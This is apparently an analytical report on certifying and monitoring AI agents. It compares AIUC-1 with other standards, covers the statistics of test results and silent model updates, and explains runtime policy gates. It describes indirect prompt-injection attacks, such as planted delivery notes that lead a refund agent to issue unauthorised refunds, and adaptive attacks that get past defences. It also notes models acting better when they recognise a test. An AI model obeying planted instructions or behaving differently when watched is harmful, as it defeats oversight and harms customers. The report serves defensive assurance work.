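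Most of the report's comparison of the four standards is easy to confirm and looks fair, but the entry most favourable to AIUC-1 is doubtful. AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that the report describes as performance-based. According to the report, an agent must meet certain benchmarks in standardised tests every quarter to be certified. The July 2026 text of AIUC-1 contains no such benchmarks, though AIUC may set them elsewhere.

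The report explains that a performance-based car standard would set a maximum braking distance, while a weaker one would only require that the car have brakes. By that measure, the July text is closer to the weaker kind, since it requires safeguards and quarterly testing but doesn't set the level of performance they must meet. The report also credits AIUC-1 with "robust guarantees for external stakeholders", which is hard to reconcile with AIUC's own caution against treating certification as a guarantee.

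AIUC-1 and ISO 42001 have more in common than this comparison suggests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues class both as standards that an assessor can directly judge conformity against, and NIST's and OWASP's documents as reference works. Much of AIUC-1 concerns what an organisation does, such as naming a person to approve changes, checking suppliers, writing failure plans and acting on test results. Its technical tests set it apart, so the missing thresholds matter a good deal.

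### NIST and British guidance

Governments have so far produced more guidance on agents than standards anyone can certify against. NIST has launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led technical standards and protocols, out of concern that people will make little use of agents they can't trust or can't connect to other systems. The initiative may lead to standards that certifiers adopt, but it does not itself set requirements for an auditor to check.

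NIST's work on identity is more concrete. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST took comments until April 2. AIUC-1 makes unique identities for agents optional, and a tested NIST method would weaken the argument that they are too difficult to require.

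NIST is also working on control overlays, which adapt its general security controls to particular kinds of AI system. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that NIST aimed to release a draft cybersecurity profile for AI in the summer, subject to approval, along with guidance on overlays. An overlay is the closest thing in NIST's programme to an audit checklist. A private auditor could test the refund agent against one, but NIST would not issue a certificate.

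British guidance is firmer on runtime controls. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, interim guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in August called for a unique identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, tamper-proof logs and the ability to halt agents immediately. In May, the NCSC and agencies from four other countries had recommended a central policy decision on every action an agent takes. Each of these controls is either optional in AIUC-1 or missing from its core measures, so a certified agent could fall well short of the guidance.

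The same article reports a form of assurance that avoids many of the difficulties with agents. FIOR, a British company, sells a gateway that checks an agent's identity and permissions and blocks unauthorised actions. The security firm NCC Group used an NCSC method to assess 72 claims about version 26.2 of the gateway. It identified no unmet claims and one area of doubt, about accessibility.

The product is a policy gate, so conventional assessment suits it, but the result applies only to the gateway. If the shop put its refund agent behind the gateway and wrote a rule allowing refunds of up to $10,000, the gateway would enforce that rule as written.

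### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties mainly on AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. People must also be able to oversee them during use, including by intervening or stopping them. AIUC-1 has no equally firm requirement for stopping an agent. But a shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its maker would have no duty under these rules to keep such logs.

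The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out the more basic problem that the major AI regulations were written before AI was deployed as agents. They add that such rules assume an assessor can break down a word like "accuracy" into things to measure, but offer little guidance on how.

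European standards bodies are drafting technical standards to fill in that detail. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted is presumed to meet the matching duties in the Act. Many high-risk systems will still reach the market without an outside certificate, because the Act lets most providers outside regulated product sectors assess their own conformity and issue what ISO calls a declaration.

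Trout and colleagues expect American judges to look to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework rather than ISO 42001 when they decide whether a company took reasonable care, even though companies can be certified only against ISO 42001. They point to cybersecurity cases, in which US courts rarely refer to ISO 27001 and usually use NIST's cybersecurity framework, apparently because it is free, public and official. A certificate would almost never settle a negligence case on its own, though the test records behind it could help the refund agent's maker defend itself.

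The report also describes proposals for public supervision of private certifiers. A government would license independent verification organisations to test AI products against their own standards, and could revoke the licence of any that did so badly. AIUC currently has no supervisor with that power. If a product passed, its maker would be presumed to have taken due care. A weak standard would then help companies defend themselves in court as well as sell their products, and the report warns that governments could lock a premature or easily gamed standard into law.

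## Three views on whether a certificate must be checked while the agent runs

Even if certifiers were supervised more strictly, it would still be unclear what a certificate issued in January shows about the refund agent in May. AIUC and its auditors think quarterly retests and a yearly audit keep the certificate useful. Some engineers and researchers want evidence from every action the agent takes. Zhao argues that no evidence can settle a claim as broad as "this agent is secure", so the claim has to change first.

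### Periodic audits with frequent retests

AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and his colleague David Meyer defend periodic audits in *The Trust Gap in AI*, a Security & GRC Decoded podcast interview. They rely on thousands of tests to estimate how often an agent fails, because it can respond differently to the same input.

According to Meyer, AIUC designs these tests by first listing scenarios that the agent might meet in production. Each scenario pairs a risk, such as leaking data, with a type of attack, such as disguising a request in an unusual encoding. For the refund agent, one scenario might pair unauthorised refunds with planted delivery notes. AIUC then chooses a mix of scenarios that it considers representative of the agent's real exposure, and runs enough prompts to reach statistical significance.

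AIUC combines these tests with an inspection of the agent's safeguards. To assess offensive speech, for example, it tries to provoke the agent and grades the answers. Someone also checks which guardrails the company has configured in the code. Meyer argues that together these show that the company has taken precautions and that the precautions work.

Sensiba, an audit firm, makes much the same case. It calls AIUC-1 the only certification that combines such tests with an accredited auditor's review of code and logs. Chris Roe, a partner at the firm, says this gives clients "independent evidence of how their agents behave in practice". Sensiba earns money from these audits, but an outsider's examination is better evidence than the maker's own claims.

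The quarterly retests are meant to keep the evidence up to date. According to Meyer, they should catch changes in the product or the underlying model, and AIUC adds the results to an audit report of about a hundred pages.

AIUC recommends reassessing an agent when it changes between tests. Its submission to the Financial Stability Board introduces the operating envelope, meaning the tasks, data, tools, limits and approvals within which an institution has approved an agent. If a change takes the agent outside its envelope, the institution should revisit its decision before expanding use. For smaller changes, AIUC prefers to reassess only the affected parts, if the institution can show which parts the change did not affect. For example, a shop that gave its refund agent a new tool for changing addresses would retest tool calls and data access, but could keep its earlier results on offensive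 speech.

Much of this approach's appeal is that it keeps costs down. Dattani says companies often need six months to prepare for the assessment, but many customers can then use the same report. Schellman (2026) says bespoke risk assessments slow procurement, and a small company could hardly afford to commission its own tests of every agent it buys.

Dattani also supplies part of the insurance argument for strict tests. Insurers at Lloyd's of London worked with AIUC on a policy for certified companies, and insurers pay AIUC a fee for its certification data. The fee gives AIUC less reason to require strict tests than having to pay claims would, but insurers would presumably stop buying data that did not predict losses.

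This position is vulnerable to one of Dattani's own arguments. He says that three years of data on losses caused by ChatGPT would not help insure today's coding agents, because the technology changes too fast. Test results can go out of date for the same reason. AIUC addresses this by repeating the tests every quarter, which works only if agents and attacks change slowly enough for the results to stay valid between tests.

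AIUC also promises more in some public statements than in others. In the podcast, Dattani says that AIUC wants security leaders to be able to "definitively answer can I trust this AI agent". In its submission, AIUC takes a far more cautious position, which is much easier to defend, and warns against treating certification as "synonymous with assurance". Certification ordinarily shows that something meets specified criteria, whereas assurance of a particular deployment evaluates whether its controls suit that use and, where relevant, work there. AIUC adds that neither guarantees safety or relieves the institution of accountability.

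### Evidence from every action

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on Futurium, a discussion platform of the European Commission, argues that evidence of this oversight has to cover each action because an agent works one tool call at a time, and that a validated model and an installed dashboard would not be enough. The post gives its author's view, not the Commission's.

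The author's example is an agent that can read, export and delete data. Each action could pass a reasonable safety test on its own, but together they let the agent send a copy of a customer database to a stranger and then delete the original. The author concludes that testing before release cannot list everything an agent will do in production. For example, an agent with ten tools can make a million different sequences of six calls, even before counting different amounts, recipients and files.

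The post therefore recommends that, for every consequential action, the system record whether it allowed the action, denied it or sent it to a person. Any risk score should come with a range, because a score of 0.4 with a range of 0.15 to 0.85 warrants more caution than one with a range of 0.35 to 0.45. Any tampering with the log should be detectable, and the system should recalibrate its scores as tools and users change.

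The example also shows that checking each action by itself is not enough. A gate that checked only the export request could approve it for the same reason the tester did. The gate can recognise the pattern only if it also takes the agent's earlier actions into account.

In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position because language models are unpredictable. They want a policy gate outside the model to allow or block each action. They note that Microsoft and Cisco have built products on this premise, and cite a similar recommendation from US and allied cybersecurity agencies. AIUC-1, by contrast, calls for companies to prevent unauthorised actions (B006) but does not specify how to enforce this at runtime. Joshi and colleagues have built a prototype to fill that gap.

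They also describe how an agent can gain authority without anyone deciding that it should. In financial services, companies introduce agents to support human decisions, then drop confirmation steps and raise limits a little at a time. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system, but the rules written for a cautious pilot still apply. For example, a shop might require approval for every refund in January, drop the requirement in February and double the refund cap in March. An auditor in April would see the current settings but might not learn who authorised each change. If the log recorded which rules and whose authority applied to each refund, the auditor could trace the changes.

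Remy Wehrung, commenting on the Futurium post, objects that the more basic question is why anyone gave an agent permission to read, export and delete the same data. Withholding the export tool would have prevented the theft without monitoring. Wehrung also fears a regime of permanent suspicion, and notes that regulators do not review every bank employee's keystrokes.

Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, replies that banks do score every transaction automatically and send only a few to staff. Sirkkavaara also says that without records from operation, a company's explanation of why it granted certain permissions is an unsupported claim, which amounts to "governance-by-affidavit". The two eventually agree that careful design and runtime evidence complement each other. Wehrung is right about the example, but a designer can't always remove the dangerous combination of permissions. A refund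 agent has to read orders and issue refunds, and those two permissions are enough for the delivery-note attack.

The legal argument is less certain than the practical one. The author concedes that the Act does not prescribe a technical architecture for oversight, and asks readers whether conformity assessment bodies expect records per action, per session or per day. Assessors might accept much less than a decision on every tool call. For an agent outside the high-risk category, such as the shop's, the case for these records rests on their practical value.

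### Narrower claims

More tests and records are of limited use unless someone has decided what result would prove a claim wrong. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao calls a claim auditable only when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable under this definition because it specifies none of the four.

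The idea comes from ordinary assurance work. Before accepting an engagement, an accountant asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can get the necessary evidence. Zhao applies the same questions to each claim about an agent, and wants the operator and auditor to agree on the rule before they look at the records.

Suppose the refund agent's maker claims that its agent "handles refunds securely". A checkable version would be that every refund the agent issued in June was for $100 or less, as version 3 of the refund policy requires. The auditor would check this against the payment service's log. One authenticated refund of $140 would contradict the claim. To support it, the auditor would need to find no refunds above $100 and have evidence that the log contains every refund. If some records were missing and the rest showed no breach, the claim would be undecidable, and the auditor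 would name the missing records.

Making a claim checkable can weaken it considerably. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a law firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The checkable version covers only emails with attachments, in one month, under one version of the policy, and it lets a person approve a batch of documents in advance. A client might care just as much about confidential text in an email with no attachment.

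Test results need the same treatment. Zhao reran a benchmark of methods for spotting agents with more permissions than their task requires. One rule-based method scored 0.654 overall on a 0-to-1 scale that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and a method that flagged every agent scored 0.601. "Our tool detects excessive permissions" would summarize those results poorly, so a buyer would do better to ask for the score on agents like its own.

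Publicity for AIUC-1 certificates often makes much broader claims. UiPath announced that its certification validates that its agents "operate safely and securely in real-world business environments". The statement doesn't specify a policy, a period or a result that would count against it. UiPath could instead report how many times a named version of one product leaked customer data in a stated number of attempts, and a buyer could check that figure against the audit report.

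Narrow claims also have drawbacks. A company can choose claims that are true but unimportant, just as it can choose which agent to certify. A small shop may want a simple yes or no, and would have to work that out from thirty precise statements. Zhao's method is also untested, and the law firm's records are invented. Zhao proposes a trial in which researchers would plant violations, delete some of the evidence and see whether auditors still reached the right verdicts.

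### Common ground

The advocates of these positions agree more than their slogans suggest. None of them defends a single assessment that lasts for the life of the agent, or thinks that testing the model alone is enough. They all trust records of what the agent did more than the model's own account of its reasoning. They also separate evidence from decisions based on it. AIUC leaves the decision to deploy with the institution, the Futurium author says that runtime records do not amount to a conformity assessment, and Zhao leaves questions of legal responsibility to others.

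In its submission, AIUC recommends much of what its critics want, including a defined operating envelope and records of each tool call and policy decision. But its certificate makes many of those records optional, so the practical dispute is mostly about what a company should have to produce before calling an agent certified.

Some companies already sell a combination. Credo AI, which makes AI governance software, advertises continuous monitoring with the line "Not quarterly audits or static checklists". But in September 2026 it added AIUC-1 to its platform, promising to turn independent assurance into "continuous governance". A shop could sensibly buy a tested agent, put a gate in front of its payment service and make only claims that the gate's records can support. Each measure costs money, and how much a buyer should rely on it depends on three factual questions.

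### Three questions that divide them

**How long a test result stays valid depends on how quickly the agent's failure rate changes.** If the refund agent fails about as often in May as it did in January, quarterly tests are inexpensive and miss little. If a model update or a new attack can suddenly change the failure rate, a buyer may be relying on results that no longer describe the agent's behavior.

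**Which security properties can anyone check while the agent runs?** Software can easily compare a refund with a $100 limit, but it is much harder for it to judge whether the customer deserved the money. The more of the serious risks that can be written as simple limits, the more a company can rely on gates that check each action before allowing it, and on the records of those checks. For the other risks, a buyer would still have to rely on tests and human judgement, even with a complete log of every action.

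All three views rely on the agent's records: AIUC's auditors review logs, advocates of runtime evidence want a record of every action, and Zhao's verdicts depend on records. If a company can secretly leave a refund that broke the rule out of its log, the violation may go undetected under all three.

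## How long a test result stays valid

Even on the day testing ends, a run of passed tests is weaker evidence than its length suggests. If an agent fails each independent test with probability *p*, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is about 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is about −3. For 2,000 tests, roughly the number of risk scenarios UiPath reports, the bound is 0.15%. An agent that passed them all could still fail in up to 150 of every 100,000 similar actions.

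This is only an illustration, as no certified agent is known to have passed every test. Each failure raises the bound, to about 0.24% for one failure in 2,000 tests and about 0.32% for two.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, match the conditions of real use, and were run on a system that hasn't changed since testing. Independence is doubtful if testers write a few scenarios and reword each one many times. Suppose the 2,000 tests consist of 40 scenarios in 50 wordings each. If the agent always passes or fails all the wordings of a scenario together, the tests are equivalent to only 40 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 7%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between wordings leaves the equivalent of about 340 independent tests and a bound of 0.9%.

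A clean run is also stronger evidence about the whole mix of tests than about any one risk. If only 20 of the 2,000 tests involve unauthorised refunds, the agent could pass them all and still issue such refunds in up to 14% of similar cases. A buyer who cares mainly about refunds should ask how many tests covered them.

### Attackers search for the failures

Testers can imitate ordinary customers by sampling the kinds of messages customers send. Attackers instead look for the rare messages that make the agent fail, and they can reuse any they find. A low failure rate on typical messages is therefore weak evidence that the agent will resist attacks.

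Public competitions give a better idea of what a determined attacker can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. The participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, files, web pages and other material that an agent would read. They did not know which of 13 models they were attacking. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

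Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants were not running out of working attacks. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 140 independent attempts. The participants eventually broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

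The attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they were trying to cause, advantages that a stranger attacking the shop's refund agent would lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against using them to measure security in real deployments. Developers of several of the models sponsored the competition, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper.

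An earlier competition produced similar results on a larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused more than 62,000 policy violations, or about 3.4% of attempts. On a curated subset of the challenge, a single attempt broke 20% to 60% of the rules under test, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may resist longer, but the increase from one attempt to ten shows how much a result can depend on how many times testers try.

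Defences also look much better against attacks that don't adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes two defences that let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of attacks refined against them. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences in one earlier evaluation and all eight defences examined in another. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested agents with a standard set of attacks, then with versions revised in response to each agent's behaviour. It concludes that results on the fixed set are an incomplete guide. It also found that some revised attacks made models more cautious, so adaptation doesn't always help the attacker.

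B001, the AIUC-1 requirement on adversarial testing, does not specify whether testers may revise an attack after it fails. For the refund agent, fifty attempts by a tester who rewrites the delivery note each time are much better evidence than fifty fixed notes. Even so, an attacker could make more than fifty attempts in an afternoon. The number of attempts before the first success may be the most useful figure for a buyer, but few test summaries include it.

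Models can also sometimes recognise that they are in a test, so an agent may behave better for its testers than for its customers.

### Changes that put a result in doubt

Even a thorough test covers only the system as it was when tested. AIUC counts a change as material if it could reasonably alter, among other things, the system's risk or the effectiveness of a control. The table compares AIUC's list of material changes, from its submission to the Financial Stability Board, with E004, the AIUC-1 requirement on approving changes.

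| Change on AIUC's list | Example for the refund agent | Named in E004? |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version, provider or safety settings | The provider updates the model | Only the choice of model |
| Prompts, retrieval sources or guardrails | The maker adds a sentence to the system prompt | Yes, except retrieval sources |
| Data sources or the data seen in use | Customers start writing in Spanish | No |
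| Tools and connected systems | The agent can now change delivery addresses | No |
| Permissions, limits or approval thresholds | The refund cap rises from $100 to $1,000 | No |
| Memory, autonomy or delegation | The agent starts keeping notes on customers | No |
| Monitoring, logging or human oversight | Staff stop reviewing large refunds | No |
| Hosting or critical suppliers | The maker moves to a cheaper model host | No |
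| Scale, location, customers or use | The agent starts handling wholesale orders | Only changes to the users' workflow |
| Threats, incidents or falling performance | A new kind of attack spreads | Only a material shift in performance |

E004 also covers other changes with a material effect, so a company can't ignore the change even if the answer is "no". But somebody has to notice the effect first, and E004's example of a 10% shift in performance can miss a serious loss of security. If a model update took the refund agent from the best result in the 2026 competition to the worst, the share of attacks it resists would fall by only 8%, while successful attacks would rise seventeenfold. A company that measured successful attacks would see the change at once, but E004 doesn't specify which measure to use.

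A change that crosses the threshold also triggers only the company's own tests and sign-off. The July text requires no outside test until the next quarterly one, however large the change.

### How far behaviour can shift

Recent experiments suggest that AIUC is right to include small edits to a prompt. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models 100 scenarios in which the record of earlier steps contained three harmful actions, and asked them to choose the next action. Two Claude models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 tests without a failure would put the failure rate below about 3%. When the researchers added one sentence to the system prompt asking the model to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, the same models chose an unsafe action 91% to 98% of the time.

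This is an extreme case, because the history was full of bad examples for the model to be consistent with. But the sentence looks harmless, and the maker of a refund agent could add something similar so that customers with the same complaint get the same answer. If the agent had already obeyed a few planted notes, the new sentence might make it more likely to keep obeying them.

The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared system prompts that encouraged tool use with prompts that stressed safety. The rate of safe behaviour in tool calls ranged from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2, and from 74% to 95% for Claude. A maker who switches models but keeps the prompt may therefore find that the prompt affects safety much more, or much less, than before.

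The software around the model also affects test results. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) sent harmful requests to models on their own and to the same models inside five agent systems built for scientific work. An adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone, but on 38% to 60% when the model was part of an agent. For the newer GPT-6-Luna, the rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. Some agent systems made little difference to the success rate of simpler attacks, and a few combinations of model and agent system were safer than the model alone. These attacks came from users asking for something harmful, not from planted text, so the figures don't carry over directly to a refund agent.

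They do weaken AIUC's case for retesting only the parts of a system that a change has affected. Because a language model processes its prompt, its tool descriptions and the customer's message together, a new tool could in principle affect how the agent responds to anything. The company would probably have to rerun some of the supposedly unaffected tests to show that they were unaffected.

A new model version can be more or less secure than the one it replaces. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on additional models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

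Newer models are not reliably safer, however. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) attacked four generations of Google's Gemma models, and the third generation produced harmful content most often in each of three runs. The paper calls this evidence directional because there were only three runs. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tested agents built on 12 models, also found that some updates reduced successful attacks, but the size of the improvement varied between model families.

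In the Gemma experiment, attacks that worked on one generation of the model worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. If the refund agent's maker upgrades the model and reruns last quarter's successful attacks, nearly all of them might fail. The maker could easily conclude that the upgrade had fixed the problem, when the new model just had different weaknesses. Old attacks sometimes transfer better, and those that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Still, a retest after a change of model should include a search for new attacks.

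### Updates that nobody announces

A company can retest after a change only if it knows about the change. Suppose outside testers examine the refund agent every 90 days, and the provider updates the model without telling anyone. If the update is equally likely to come on any day, it arrives on average 45 days before the next test. An agent that handles 1,000 conversations a day would handle 45,000 on an untested version. If the update raised the rate of wrong refunds from 0.1% to 1%, the shop would make about 450 wrong refunds instead of 45.

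Silent changes are common enough to matter. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses customers' software uses to reach a hosted model. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities normally fluctuate a little, so the researchers looked for large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

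At that rate, an agent with quarterly tests would spend a little over a month of each year on a version its testers had never seen. The rate varied widely between providers. Endpoints at Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, changed about 2.2 times a year, while the researchers detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Under the 3/*n* rule, however, detecting no changes in 6.9 years of combined observation is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.4 a year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, so an agent built on a leading closed model may face fewer.

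A suspected change may be harmless. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it doesn't measure security. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details.

A later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), tracked 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes is easier to confirm because the provider recorded it in a public log. The provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion, so software that asked for the smaller model by name got answers from the larger one.

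### What better testing can repair

The simplest protection is to pin the model version, so that the agent keeps using the version that passed the tests. Providers commonly offer this, and it should prevent most unannounced updates. The clean record of OpenAI's endpoints suggests that some providers do keep pinned versions unchanged. But a pinned version can still behave differently if the computers that run it change. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks (Chauvin et al., 2026).

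Pinning is also temporary, because providers eventually retire old models. Until then, the agent keeps the old version's weaknesses, and attackers have longer to find them. A company that had stayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro to preserve its test results would have kept the more vulnerable model.

Retests triggered by change cover the updates a company knows about. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block a model update until it meets set standards for safety and performance. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a set of tests based on past failures and incidents, and rerunning it whenever the model, prompts, memory or tool policies change. The survey also recommends releasing the new version to a small part of the company's traffic first and withdrawing it if results get worse. It would apply stricter rules to agents with powerful tools than to those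 that only read data, since every check slows down useful improvements. By that standard, the refund agent needs the stricter rules, while looser ones could be enough for an agent that only tracks parcels.

When several things change at once, it is harder to tell which one caused a problem. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, treats changing the model and the prompt at the same time as the riskiest case, and advises testing each change separately before testing both together.

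These checks don't help with a silent update unless something detects it. The method in the 2026 study can do this using only the model's ordinary output, and running it hourly costs about $0.52 per endpoint per year. It did not work on every endpoint, and it would not show whether the agent had become less secure, but the maker could use it to decide when to run a proper test. AIUC could require this without much burden on anyone, and it would remove a good part of the 45-day gap.

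Continuous automated testing measures the agent's behaviour directly. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant that starts occasionally ignoring an instruction after an unannounced update. The assistant reports no errors, so ordinary monitoring misses the problem, and weeks pass before anyone finds the cause. Regular tests of that instruction would have caught the problem much sooner.

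The gain can be large even with a modest number of tests. Suppose the refund agent's maker runs 200 tests every night and raises an alarm if the agent fails two or more. If an update raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, the alarm would go off on about 60% of nights, so the maker would usually know within two days. Before the update, the same rule would cause a false alarm about once every two months. These figures again assume independent tests, and a smaller rise would take longer to detect.

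Nightly tests cannot easily keep up with attackers. A fixed set of tests becomes less informative as the maker adjusts the agent to pass it, and attackers can try things outside it. Trout and colleagues estimate that new uses and vulnerabilities of AI agents develop over about four months, so testers who return every three months are only slightly ahead. Automated attacks that adapt to the agent's responses help, though the competitions suggest that skilled people remain good at finding what others have missed. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models, because fixed collections of attacks go out of date quickly.

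Quarterly tests by people who are free to invent new attacks would therefore still be worth paying for, even if the maker pinned its model and tested it every night. The $100 limit in the payment service, a policy gate outside the model, needs much less testing. Last year's test of the limit is still good evidence if the code, its settings and the ways the agent can move money haven't changed.

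## Which security properties can be checked during operation

The $100 refund limit stays reliable between tests because the payment service applies it to every refund. A shop has other requirements for its agent, such as answering every complaint and protecting every customer's privacy, but software can't enforce them all in the same way. The theory of which rules a monitor can enforce is much older than AI agents but applies to them with little change.

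### Safety, liveness and comparisons between runs

The theory treats one run of a program as a sequence of events. For the refund agent, these are messages, tool calls, approvals and payments. A property is a rule that any single run either satisfies or breaks.

"No refund above $100 without approval" is a safety property. A run that violates it does so at an identifiable moment, such as when the payment service sends an unapproved $140 refund, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A monitor that checks the request just before that moment can block it.

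"The agent eventually answers every complaint" is a liveness property. No finite log can prove that the agent broke this rule, because the answer could still come later. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines a property as a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. The paper also proves that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "staff approve each large refund and the customer then gets the money" combines the safety property "no payment before approval" with the liveness property "payment eventually follows approval".

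Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program before a breach can enforce only safety properties. For example, halting the refund agent prevents a bad payment but doesn't ensure that complaints get answered.

Companies can partly get around this by setting a deadline. "The agent answers every complaint within 48 hours" is a safety property, because a log can show that 48 hours passed without an answer. But a monitor would have to act itself to prevent the breach, for example by passing the complaint to an employee after 40 hours. Blocking the agent's actions wouldn't get the complaint answered.

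Liveness matters for security because an attacker may want the agent to do nothing. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps a company's security team respond to intrusions. If the agent never isolates an infected computer, a gate that checks each action has nothing to block. The paper's system instead checks the agent's plan, which a model writes as a short program, before the agent carries it out. Software called a model checker confirms that every path through the program includes the isolation step.

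In one test, CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified gate that looked only at single calls rejected one. The researchers expected this difference because they chose rules that such a gate can't easily express. The check also shows only that the plan contains the isolation step, and the isolation tool could still fail when the agent calls it.

Some confidentiality rules are harder to check because a single run can't show whether the agent broke them. Suppose the refund agent must not reveal who the shop's customers are. A stranger asks about Jane Smith's order, and the agent replies that it can't discuss other people's orders. That reply looks harmless in the log, but if the agent says "I can't find that name" whenever someone is not a customer, the reply reveals that Jane is one. To find the leak, someone has to compare this run with one in which Jane is not a customer.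 Clarkson and Schneider (2010) call such rules hyperproperties because they apply to sets of runs.

Testers can make the comparison by running the agent twice and changing only Jane's record. During operation, it is usually more practical to apply a stricter rule to single runs, such as "an agent answering one customer may not read another customer's record". If the agent can't read Jane's record, the record can't affect the reply. A gate can enforce this rule, but it will also block some harmless requests, such as one from Jane's husband about a parcel they are both waiting for.

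### How a policy gate works

If the refund agent requests a $140 refund, a policy gate handles the request in roughly five steps:

1. It intercepts the tool call before the payment service receives it.
2. It reads the structured parts of the call, which here are the tool's name, the order number and the amount.
3. It looks up any other facts the rules need, such as whether an employee has approved this refund and how much the customer has already received today.
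4. It applies the rules. With no approval on file, $140 breaks the limit.
5. It allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person, and records the decision.

Schneider modelled this kind of monitor as a simple machine that moves between states. The gate starts in the state "not approved", moves to "approved" when an employee signs off, and allows the payment only in that state. Because its state can record earlier calls, a gate can also enforce rules about sequences of calls, such as a limit on refunds per day.

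The gate is reliable only if every refund has to pass through it and the agent can't alter the rules or the facts in step three. It may also allow two refunds when it should allow only one, if both calls arrive together and it checks them against the same daily total.

None of the five steps depends on why the model requested the refund, so the gate treats a given tool call the same way whether a planted note or a genuine complaint led to it.

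### AgentSpec, Progent and AgenticRei

Researchers have built several general-purpose gates for agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, one rule requires the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Other responses include stopping the agent, running a preset action, and asking the model to reconsider. The last response depends on the model's judgement, so it can't guarantee anything.

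AgentSpec was tested on three kinds of agent. With its rules in place, a household robot agent carried out none of the hazardous tasks it was given, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving agent obeyed traffic rules in every run across eight scenarios.

The paper claims that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe executions by an agent that writes and runs code, but the detailed results are less clear. The agent tried to run code 422 times in response to risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw. The researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

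Checking the rules took less than 3 milliseconds, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the code agent. Writing good rules is harder than checking them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87% of the risky code but prevented violations in only five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, o1 turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

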